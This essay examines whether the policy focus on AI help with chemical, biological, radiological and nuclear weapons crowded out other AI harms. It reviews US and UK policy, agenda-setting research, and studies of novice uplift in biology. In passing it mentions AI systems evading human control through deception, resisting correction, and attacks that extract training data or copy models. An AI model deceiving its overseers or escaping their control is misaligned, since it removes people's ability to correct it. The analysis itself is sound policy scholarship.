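# Did the Focus on Weapons of Mass Destruction Crowd Out Other AI Harms?

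## The weapons frame, and what crowding out would mean

Weapons of mass destruction are, roughly, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Between 2022 and 2026, the fear that AI could help someone build one became a leading reason that governments, especially the US government, gave for overseeing the most capable AI models. The weapons frame is the habit of presenting AI risk mainly as the risk that a model helps someone cause mass casualties with a CBRN weapon.

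People who work on AI disagree about the effects of this emphasis on weapons. Scholars of AI ethics say that it drew attention away from harms already under way, such as discrimination, damage to jobs and the growing power of a few companies. Some AI safety researchers say instead that concern about terrorists using chatbots displaced concern that AI systems will escape human control or help a small group seize power. Defenders of the frame answer that without it there would be very little oversight of these models.

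### The terms of the dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label passes to new models every few months. Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, which can happen even when no user means harm. At the extreme, misalignment could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system.

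The weapons frame is about misuse, and its central measure is uplift, the ability a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. A model that only repeats what a library already holds gives no uplift, however sinister its answers look. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic gave an early public account of an attempt to measure uplift. Over six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts studied whether AI models could fill in the steps in making a biological weapon that require specialist knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. The models of the day could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei was alarmed because he extrapolated that in two or three years, without safeguards, models might fill in all of them.

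Four harms are repeatedly said to have been crowded out. Discrimination is the oldest concern, for example a hiring system that marks down applicants of one sex or race. Damage to jobs includes job losses and worse jobs. Concentration of power means that AI gives a few companies, officials or states much more economic, political or military power over everyone else. The fourth is misalignment, which makes the dispute odd because people worried about misalignment and people worried about discrimination have often called each other's concern a distraction.

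### How the frame entered policy, 2022 to 2026

The first landmark for the weapons frame was an experiment involving chemical weapons. A small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had software called MegaSyn that proposed new drug molecules and used toxicity data to avoid dangerous ones. Its researchers reversed that aim and asked for molecules similar to the nerve agent VX. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that a 2015 Mac produced 40,000 substances in under six hours, including VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that might be toxic. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, because someone has to make the substance and deliver it, but the experiment was cheap and easy to explain.

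In 2023 the worry shifted to chatbots and biology. Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container of a dozen test tubes to a briefing for officials next door to the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if properly assembled, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, by the weapons and biosecurity specialists Hersman and Nelson (2026), describes the briefing as a turning point for security officials. Amodei's testimony followed in July, and Reuters reported the response under the headline *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). By the end of October, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that, among much else, included help with CBRN weapons in an official definition of dangerous models.

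The language became stronger in 2024. A report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI described advanced AI as creating new categories of "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" risk, according to Claims Journal's *AI is Creating New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). In June the Department of Homeland Security published a report to the president on AI and CBRN threats, which its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction office wrote, according to Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*.

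The weapons frame persisted after Biden left office. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but his administration's AI Action Plan that July also proposed defences against AI-assisted biological attack. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. China also released a statement on AI in July 2025. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that the American and Chinese documents both make a category error by treating AI as a class of weapons.

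In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The letter, published in Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), is a useful check on Amodei's forecast because the two or three years had passed. It reports that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own specialties, and it calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, could also sign because the case for screening DNA orders does not depend on any particular view of AI. A month later Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost every AI leader its writers asked in private named a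 killer pathogen as the risk that worried them most, and that this possibility influenced every federal debate about reviewing models before release. By then cybersecurity was also a major concern. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an executive order on advanced AI, also from June 2026, that deals mainly with cyber risks.

### Mostly biology

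Although the frame is named after four kinds of weapon, nearly every landmark after the nerve-agent experiment concerns biological ones. Amodei mentioned nuclear technology and chemistry but presented findings only on biology.

Hersman and Nelson object to this from inside the field. They argue that companies and their advisers have built their safety work around the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and pay much less attention to states, organised terrorist groups, chemical weapons and improvised explosives. In their view, a pandemic virus is a poor proxy for these other threats. Making and using sarin, a nerve agent, has little in common with making and spreading a virus, so a test for one risk is a poor measure of the other. Yet some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic and give no details about chemical or explosive attacks. Hersman and Nelson add that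 someone who explores a chemical attack with an AI model today may be rehearsing for a biological one, and a system tuned only to the worst case would miss the warning.

Their essay does not count tests or staff, and the neglect is probably uneven. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists chemical weapons among the centre's main concerns, alongside cybersecurity and biosecurity. Still, the complaint shows that a frame can narrow attention even among the dangers it is supposed to cover. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* finds the same narrowing within biology, where assessments of AI risk have concentrated on deliberate attacks and paid less attention to laboratory accidents. AI could make such accidents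 more common just by bringing more people, some of them poorly equipped, into advanced biological work.

### Weapons and extinction are different frames

Much of the argument about distraction is aimed at existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, which overlaps with the weapons frame but is not the same. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes by which AI might lead to extinction. The first is accidents and misuse, with biological and chemical weapons as the main worry. The second, which is more prominent in the literature, is AI systems that adopt goals opposed to human interests and resist correction. An engineered plague that killed everyone would belong to both frames. A sarin attack on a city would belong only to the weapons frame, because it would not threaten the species. An AI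 system could also take control of the world's infrastructure for its own ends without a terrorist being involved.

They also differ in scale. Axios cites a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and similar mass-harm capabilities at 12% by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A million deaths would be horrifying, but it is about one in every eight thousand people alive.

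In his Senate testimony, Amodei separated weapons risk from existential risk and gave a reason for focusing on weapons. He sorted risks into three groups by time. Bias, privacy and misinformation were short-term. Large-scale destruction through misused science, especially biology, was two to three years away. Existential risk from autonomous systems was long-term, and Amodei thought it too abstract and distant for policy to tackle directly. He thought it better to work on nearer dangers that would "serve as practice". Employment, he noted, did not fit neatly into any of the groups. Amodei took both weapons risk and existential risk seriously, but he presented the weapons frame partly as a practical substitute for the existential one.

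Other writers don't distinguish weapons risk from existential risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of the idea that AI systems will seek power, describes the British summit of 2023 and California's bill SB 1047 as responses to existential risk. This is only half right about the bill, because its definition of "critical harm" began with mass casualties from CBRN weapons and did not require extinction.

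The confusion affects how the evidence should be interpreted. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it very unlikely that AI systems would get out of control and destroy humanity, and said that the idea took the focus off more important things. Her objection did not apply to a chatbot that helps a competent chemist make a weapon. Similarly, an experiment in which people read about extinction does not directly measure the effect of reading about bioweapons. The effects may be similar, since both topics are frightening and remote from daily life, but that inference needs an argument. And the safety researchers' complaint makes sense only if the frames are distinct, because they say the weapons frame displaced concern about the second route to extinction.

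### What would count

Crowding out means that a harm receives less attention, legislation, money or staff than it would have if the weapons frame had not been prominent. Nobody can observe that alternative, so any judgment about crowding out depends heavily on what one assumes would have happened.

Suppose a legislature holds 100 hours of hearings on AI in one year and spends 40 of them on discrimination. The next year, after the weapons frame arrives, it holds 300 hours of hearings and spends 60 of them on discrimination. Discrimination's share has fallen from 40% to 20%, but the time it gets has risen by half. The fall in share does not by itself count as crowding out. The weapons frame crowded out hearings on discrimination only if there would have been more than 60 hours of them in that same second year without it.

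The same hearing records fit two possibilities. Interest in AI may have been growing anyway, because millions of people had started to use chatbots. In that case, the legislature would have held 200 hours of hearings even without the weapons frame, and discrimination would have received its old 40%, or 80 hours. The frame then took 20 hours away from discrimination, even though discrimination's total went up. Alternatively, perhaps only the fear of weapons would have moved the legislators. Without the frame, they would have held the same 100 hours as before, with 40 for discrimination, so the frame gave discrimination 20 extra hours.

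Swoboda and colleagues test claims about the existential frame in a similar way. For each bad effect that critics allege, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms. Investment in generative AI did soar, for instance, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the rise in worry. Neglect of a harm is also weak evidence, on its own, that the focus on weapons crowded it out. Discrimination law might stall because employers lobby against it or because an election changes the government, and it would then have stalled even without bioweapons in the news.

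Crowding out could also happen in one place and not in another. The communication scholar Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, divides the public agenda into five parts: the issues that interest groups promote, the issues in the news, the issues that ordinary people care about, the priorities of individual policymakers, and the policy that emerges, which Zhu thinks budgets measure best. For AI the places worth checking are these:

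- public concern, meaning how many people worry about a harm and how much;
- media coverage;
- legal text, for example a state law on frontier models that covers help with weapons and leaves out discrimination;
- the remits of institutions, meaning what an agency's staff have orders to examine;
- money, public and philanthropic;
- research, including which problems attract able people.

Zhu adds that there is less room for issues at each stage from interest groups to budgets. Thousands of groups can each press a cause, but a legislature passes few laws on any subject in a year. If Zhu is right, discrimination could disappear from an agency's work plan while the public worried about it as much as before, and a survey of public concern would not detect the change.

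### How one harm could push out another

The simplest way for one issue to crowd out another is for there not to be room for both. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource and argued that every arena where people discuss social problems has a finite "carrying capacity", so problems compete to get in and stay in. Zhu noted that an evening newscast on American network television ran for about 22 minutes and held 12 to 15 stories, and that people who could name as many important issues as they liked named four or five at most. When the total is fixed, a falling share means a falling amount, so the example of the hearings no longer applies.

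Zhu's model for two competing issues has one term for gains and one for losses:

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

Here ΔP is the change in the percentage of the public that names an issue as the country's most important problem. M is the amount of news about that issue and Q is the percentage worried about the rival issue, so the first term represents people won over by coverage. N is the amount of news about the rival and P is the percentage already worried about the first issue, so the second term represents people lost to the rival. All four values come from the previous period, and b and c are the strengths of the two effects, to be estimated from the data. Zhu fitted the model to 48 weeks of American polls and news from June 1990 to April 1991, for the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. The deficit and the war drew concern away from each other about equally. But news about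 either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about their effects on the economy. The test covered only these three issues, which made up about 40% of the answers in the polls. A later study by Peng and Zhu of some sixty years of the American public agenda found that competition between issues prevailed over cooperation and coexistence, according to City University of Hong Kong's summary, *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022).

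Officials' attention is also limited. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, reports that senior members of the Bush administration discounted repeated CIA warnings about al-Qaeda in the spring and summer of 2001 because they were preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that after the attacks, untested scenarios of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, often written by people from other fields, drowned out the specialists on those weapons. Both cases come from security policy, where the same officials were responsible for the competing threats. Hiring discrimination and engineered viruses normally fall to different agencies, so the effect should be weaker for AI harms until a single office is created to handle them.

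A legal definition can exclude a harm without anyone losing interest in it. Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" with a list of three abilities, which NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, reproduces: making CBRN weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain or use, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Unfair treatment of women's job applications, however severe, is not among them. The third ability partly covers misalignment. But the order's opening, in White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), also names discrimination, displaced workers and stifled competition as dangers. A reader who checks only the definition will therefore overestimate how much the order excluded.

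The third mechanism is securitization, a term from the Copenhagen School of security studies, whose main text is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), securitization begins when someone with authority declares that something with a claim to survival, such as a state or a people, faces an immediate threat to its existence. If the relevant audience accepts the declaration, that acceptance legitimates emergency measures outside the normal rules of politics. Until then, the declaration is only a "securitizing move". The theory is about how people treat a threat, regardless of the threat's size. Traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does, but only terrorism has justified mass surveillance and wars.

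Securitization could crowd out other harms in two ways. When people present an issue as a matter of survival, it takes priority over other issues, and different people handle it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to AI, points out that security establishments can classify information and restrict who takes part, and that abstract threats meet little resistance because nobody has direct experience with which to dispute them. A civil-rights lawyer who could contribute to a public hearing about AI would have no access to a classified briefing on pathogens. As a remedy, Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with security clearances combine state intelligence with company data. Their reasons are serious, but these partnerships would move more of the work into classified settings.

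It is less clear how far the weapons frame meets the full definition. The declarations are easy to find, and senators of both parties accepted them. Emergency measures are harder to find in the orders; the Congressional Research Service describes the order of June 2026 as expanding voluntary oversight but stopping short of formal licensing. The answer may also differ by country. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped how words relate to one another in official American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. It found that the three share terms such as "safety" and "risk" but build very different systems of rules around them, so what happened in the United States is weak evidence about the European Union.

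### How one worry could feed another

The opposite mechanism is just as plausible. Psychologists call the idea that fear of one threat leaves less for others a finite pool of worry, and the idea that fear spreads from one threat to related ones affect generalization. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* treats the two as competing predictions and describes the earlier evidence as mixed. If fear generalizes in the case of AI, someone who hears about chatbots and plague would become warier of all AI, including the system that screens job applications. Concern about the recession in Zhu's study rose in a similar way, from news about something else.

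The pandemic let researchers test the two ideas on a large scale, since a huge new worry arrived all at once. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 took hold, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about the climate had diminished. The residents rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus. But climate change had been a familiar issue for decades, and a concern that old may survive competition that would displace a newer one, such as bias in AI systems.

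Institutions can also spread concern when a body that exists because of one danger takes on others. In testimony in 2023, Amodei proposed something similar, a regime of compulsory tests for new models in which misuse of biology, cyber systems and radiological materials "should have top priority". He added that the same tests "could also cover" bias, misinformation, privacy and child safety, and could measure whether a system could escape control. Under that plan, fear of weapons would be the reason for funding the laboratory and staff, and testing for the other harms would be optional.

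## The case from AI ethics: possible weapons hid harms already happening

AI ethics scholars who complain about distraction usually have existential risk in mind. But *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, is the text that deals most directly with CBRN weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, and Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal.

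Khlaaf and colleagues also have an unusual view of what was neglected. Their main concern is what armed forces call ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance), which roughly means working out who and where people are and which of them to attack. They argue that the debate about military uses of AI became fixed on whether a chatbot could help someone build a CBRN weapon. Meanwhile, companies were offering the same kind of model to armed forces for surveillance and targeting.

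### From bioweapons to compute thresholds

If larger models can suddenly acquire new abilities, possibly including the ability to guide someone through making a pathogen, then regulators should watch the largest models. Computing power is easy to count, so it became the trigger for reporting. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

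The same fear supports limits on publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where its developer can't block dangerous questions. The order therefore also asked companies to report who held the weights of their most capable models and how they protected them.

Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that these measures work even against CBRN weapons. They call the link between computing power and dangerous abilities unproven, and they note that developers have matched large models with much less computing. Even without a model's weights, an attacker can learn a lot about it by sending it questions. Such attacks can reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, get the model to reproduce that data, or use its answers to train a copy. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that discussions about publishing weights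 are "futile", but this goes too far. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the papers they cite, is about taking only part of a model, while publishing the weights releases all of them.

Almost no model had reached the reporting threshold in 2024, so the rules missed the models that armed forces were already trying out. Khlaaf and colleagues say that this effectively exempted current military use, which is the most important point for the question of crowding out. The threshold also exempted almost all civilian models, such as a hospital's chatbot. But the problem is worse for military models, because a contractor can build a small model for a single task, and it may outperform a large general model at that task.

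Companies train commercial models on personal data, some of it from the public web and some from data brokers. Data on where people live, whom they know and how they spend the day is useful to advertisers, but also to an officer drawing up a list of targets. Once a model has learned from such data, the data is hard to remove. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" particular records, but one study found that the resulting change to the model could let an attacker reconstruct the deleted record. A hostile state could therefore use an American company's model to find out about Americans. A compute threshold doesn't address this danger, which depends on what the model learned rather than on its size. Another of Biden's orders, from February 2024, restricted the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to hostile countries, but it did not cover models trained on that data.

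The examples are of uneven strength. Khlaaf and colleagues say that three Israeli military systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, relied on error-prone use of personal data and contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model like the ones behind ChatGPT. Better rules for foundation models would not have reached these systems. Their examples of foundation models in military work are mostly sales pitches:

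- Microsoft suggested that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield.
- Primer Technologies, a defence contractor, advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from public sources, which are full of mistakes and deliberate deception.
- Scale AI offered US Special Operations Command an "AI ammo-factory".

In the most concrete example, which was civilian, someone connected smart glasses to a face-recognition service and passed the results to a language model, which inferred strangers' names and jobs. So in 2024 the military harm from foundation models was also partly a prediction, although much less would have to go wrong for it to happen than for an engineered pandemic.

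*Mind the Gap* proposes remedies that include limits on training with personal data, records of where a military model's data and labour came from, and a separation between military and commercial models. These are still security measures, and the paper justifies them by citing foreign adversaries and the spread of weapons. Khlaaf and colleagues want officials to keep the security frame but widen it. Their argument may be easier for a defence ministry to accept as a result, but it offers little to someone who lost a job because of biased software.

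It is also hard to show that the focus on CBRN weapons caused the neglect. The lower threshold for biological models clearly came from fear of biological weapons, but the general threshold was also meant to address cyberattacks and loss of control, which the order listed alongside CBRN. Governments also tend to exempt their armed forces from AI rules, whatever the rules cover. The EU's AI Act, for example, deals at length with discrimination but excludes systems used only for military purposes. American regulators would probably have left targeting unregulated even if nobody had mentioned bioweapons. Khlaaf and colleagues leave open whether officials omitted ISTAR to weaken regulation or simply did not think of it.

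### The visibility gap

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between real-world consequences and speculative risks. The researchers, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, sorted the harms discussed in 167 papers on foundation models into 14 categories, covering effects on individuals, society and the natural world. Bias and discrimination featured heavily, and other papers dealt with privacy, misinformation, exploited labour and the use of natural resources. Yet they argue that two of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, concentrated on technical safety and possible catastrophes.

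The review is good evidence for half of this claim, that by 2023 officials had plenty of research on present harms to use. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not count the topics in government documents, so the other half rests on their reading of the two initiatives. The 167 papers also suggest that research on present harms was doing fairly well, so if crowding out happened, it happened in the step from research to policy.

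One of their examples suggests how a harm can be overlooked even when everyone is discussing risk. A company discovers that its software for screening job applicants is racially biased. A civil-rights group sees a violation of people's rights, while the company may see a danger to its reputation. The two would measure the risk differently and accept different solutions. A definition of risk that suits the company could leave the applicants no better off.

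The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, known for showing that commercial face-analysis systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women, describes the mechanism more directly in *Unmasking AI* (2023). Buolamwini argues that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislative attention away from people whom AI already hurts. This claim can be tested against budgets and bills, so it is more useful than a general complaint about the tone of debate. Swoboda and colleagues object that the book moves between weapons systems, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them clearly. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure crowding out, but Buolamwini groups these harms because others besides large-scale physical violence are serious enough to deserve urgent attention.

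In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) put more of the blame on headlines. They argue that people give extinction too much weight because it makes a vivid story, especially as there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. They also see a conflict of interest when people who make money from AI lead the public debate about its ethics. They say the harms happening now are algorithmic bias, confident false statements by AI systems, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. In one preliminary study they cite, GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender.

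They also cite a 2023 poll by the journal *Nature* in which 58% of 1,600 scientists said that AI results could entrench bias or discrimination. The poll was about the use of AI in science, though, so we can't infer from it how they would have ranked the risk of bias relative to that of a pandemic.

Jecker and colleagues want existential risk taken seriously alongside these harms. Their argument is also hard to use against the focus on weapons, because they list nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons among the dangers that discussion of AI pushes aside, together with climate change and drug-resistant infections. They mean the weapons themselves rather than AI's help in making them, but a policy that led governments to control dangerous pathogens better would address part of their concern.

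### The Bletchley agenda

The argument became very public at Bletchley Park, where the British government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists four roundtables about risk. One dealt with misuse, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, another with unpredictable leaps in ability, and a third with loss of control. The fourth had to cover election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. So the critics were right that most of the risk sessions went to extreme risks. Four further roundtables, on what companies, governments and scientists should do, left more room for other subjects.

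*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) describes an open letter that more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent the prime minister two days before the summit. The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and the AI Now Institute. They called the summit a closed-door event and "overly focused" on speculation about remote existential risks. Their examples of present harms included an algorithm firing someone, a lender profiling an applicant by postcode, and police relying on discredited software to predict crime.

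Critics also objected to the summit's guest list. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most of the civil-society groups in town for the summit met at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave the critics some support in a speech at the American embassy on the summit's first day. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, is that not existential for him?

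In an introduction published before the summit, the UK government had already said that the meeting would concentrate on misuse and loss of control because these needed an urgent international conversation. It said misinformation, bias and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes", such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and by each country's own policies. With two days and about 100 participants, the organisers wanted to complement this work rather than duplicate it.

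This answer is reasonable if the other processes were in fact addressing those harms. The Hiroshima process is a difficult case because the British government cited it as a place where other harms were already getting attention, while Domínguez Hernández and colleagues cited it as another example of the overemphasis on catastrophe. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the British view some support, since it mentions specific G7 projects on disinformation and election integrity, and a Council of Europe treaty then under negotiation on AI, human rights and democracy. But work on disinformation does little for workers or for people affected by unfair algorithmic decisions. The other processes also got less publicity than a meeting of world leaders and the heads of the main AI companies.

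The chair's summary also records that many participants wanted to address present harms at the same time and with the same urgency. It supports *Mind the Gap* on military AI, noting that this was not a main topic on either day. The government pointed instead to a separate conference on the subject that the Netherlands and South Korea had hosted that February.

Bletchley is weaker evidence against the weapons frame in particular. At most one of the four risk roundtables covered weapons, and it also covered cyberattacks, while the open letter complained about existential risk. CSIS suggests that biosecurity was an attractive topic because every country at the summit belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, so agreement should have been fairly easy to reach. Agreeing on fair policing or surveillance would presumably have been much harder in a meeting that included both China and the United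 States. Some of the critics' subjects might therefore have made little progress there even without fear of weapons.

### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues turn the critics' scattered complaints into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk about existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation;
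- it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to focus legislation on possible future developments.

The second premise is that if talk about existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks and published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. His affiliation is a good reason to check their argument closely, although it doesn't make it wrong.

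They find both premises largely unsupported. They credit ChatGPT with the rise in investment and point out that more money could also pay for work on current problems. They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates but think this is due to the money and power executives already had. Industries also tend to play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did, so fear of extinction would be an odd lobbying tool. They see little sign that companies consistently talk about the future to avoid discussing current problems. For example, when Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline.

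The evidence on politicians comes mainly from California and Washington. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from the largest models. In Washington, President Biden's order named present harms.

They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention need not be a fixed quantity. They cite 2023 work by Grunewald, which found that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. They allow for some distraction. For instance, a regulator worried mainly about bias might put its effort into cleaning up training data, which a regulator worried about extinction might consider useless.

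The veto of SB 1047 certainly applies to the narrower claim about CBRN weapons, since the bill failed despite its emphasis on weapons. Newsom vetoed it partly because it concentrated on large models and overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised ones. Khlaaf and colleagues make a similar point about compute thresholds.

But much of the rebuttal does not address the main claim Khlaaf and colleagues make in *Mind the Gap*, which is that officials designed rules around one danger and that these rules fit other dangers badly. That claim is consistent with rising searches for AI ethics and with surveys showing that people still worry about bias. Biden's order also discussed bias, but this does not refute the claim either, because bias did not determine which models a company had to report. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models is harder for Swoboda and colleagues to explain,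 because its compulsory list of risks includes CBRN weapons and leaves out discrimination.

Swoboda and colleagues also suggest that existential risk can draw attention to other harms because it covers so many possible routes to disaster. This is plausible for extinction but much less so for a list of four kinds of weapon, since someone testing whether a model gives useful advice about anthrax has no particular reason to look at how it scores loan applications.

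The premise about companies is also stronger in the weapons version, because their leaders have warned Congress about the threat, in Amodei's testimony and in the 2026 letter on DNA screening. The letter's signers asked for a binding law, which doesn't fit the charge of self-regulation. However, the law would have bound companies that sell synthetic DNA, not the companies whose leaders signed. This shows that AI companies can take the weapons threat seriously in public without proposing new duties for themselves, though it doesn't show bad faith.

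### Is the weapons risk still hypothetical?

Khlaaf and colleagues repeatedly call CBRN risks "hypothetical". A real danger can crowd out other harms as easily as an imaginary one, but whether the danger is real matters a great deal for how governments should respond. If AI gives would-be attackers no useful help, governments could shift their attention to discrimination without increasing the risk of an attack, but if it does help them, there is a trade-off.

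In 2024 the critics had good grounds for the word. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public evidence, including four tests of whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack. In the earliest, students with no scientific training got worrying answers, but the researchers did not compare them with people using only the internet. The think tank RAND made that comparison with 45 participants and OpenAI with 100, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not publish the full details. The public evidence came from a rather small circle. Three of the four tests involved Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy founded by Casagrande, whose test tubes had alarmed officials in 2023.

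These tests were small enough to miss a real effect, and they mostly covered planning. An attacker also has to get materials, produce a live organism, test it and spread it. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected better information to success at these later stages. They were also sceptical about specialised AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules, which were unreliable and needed expert users. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but added that it would be irresponsible to dismiss it.

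Peppin and colleagues kept the same conclusion as the evidence changed between versions of their paper. The first version, from December 2024, cited OpenAI's view that its o1 models posed limited risk because creating a biological threat takes laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. The June 2025 version discussed newer systems, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic said was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology tests.

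The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which grew out of a decision at Bletchley, had already expressed more concern that January, finding that rapid progress on tests made large-scale risks in near-future models "increasingly hard to rule out". It also noted that much of the important evidence about biological weapons is confidential. Sceptics may therefore call the risk hypothetical, while officials who call it real may be unable to prove it in public.

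In May 2025 the companies began to say similar things about their own products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These were weak claims, because the companies' tests had stopped providing reassurance but had not shown that a model would make an attack succeed. A company can also benefit from announcing that its product is very powerful and carefully managed.

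A laboratory trial provides better evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a study in which 153 novices attempted the main steps of producing a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed them, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, so the models had no detectable benefit on the main measure. But because only nine people succeeded, the estimate is very uncertain. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. One sign of a benefit was that, among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet group.

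The benefit was much clearer on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their average score on a test of practical virology knowledge from 0.05 to 0.28. This is uplift in the strict sense, because the comparison group could use the internet.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial's transcripts and found that the help did not carry over to the laboratory partly because the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice. In one example, a model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. Across the reanalysis, the accuracy of the advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. Another possible reason is tacit knowledge, the skill that people get only from doing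 the work themselves. If that were the only reason, better chatbots would not change much. Accurate advice does not guarantee success at the bench, but the trial's null result applies to models that are now more than a year out of date.

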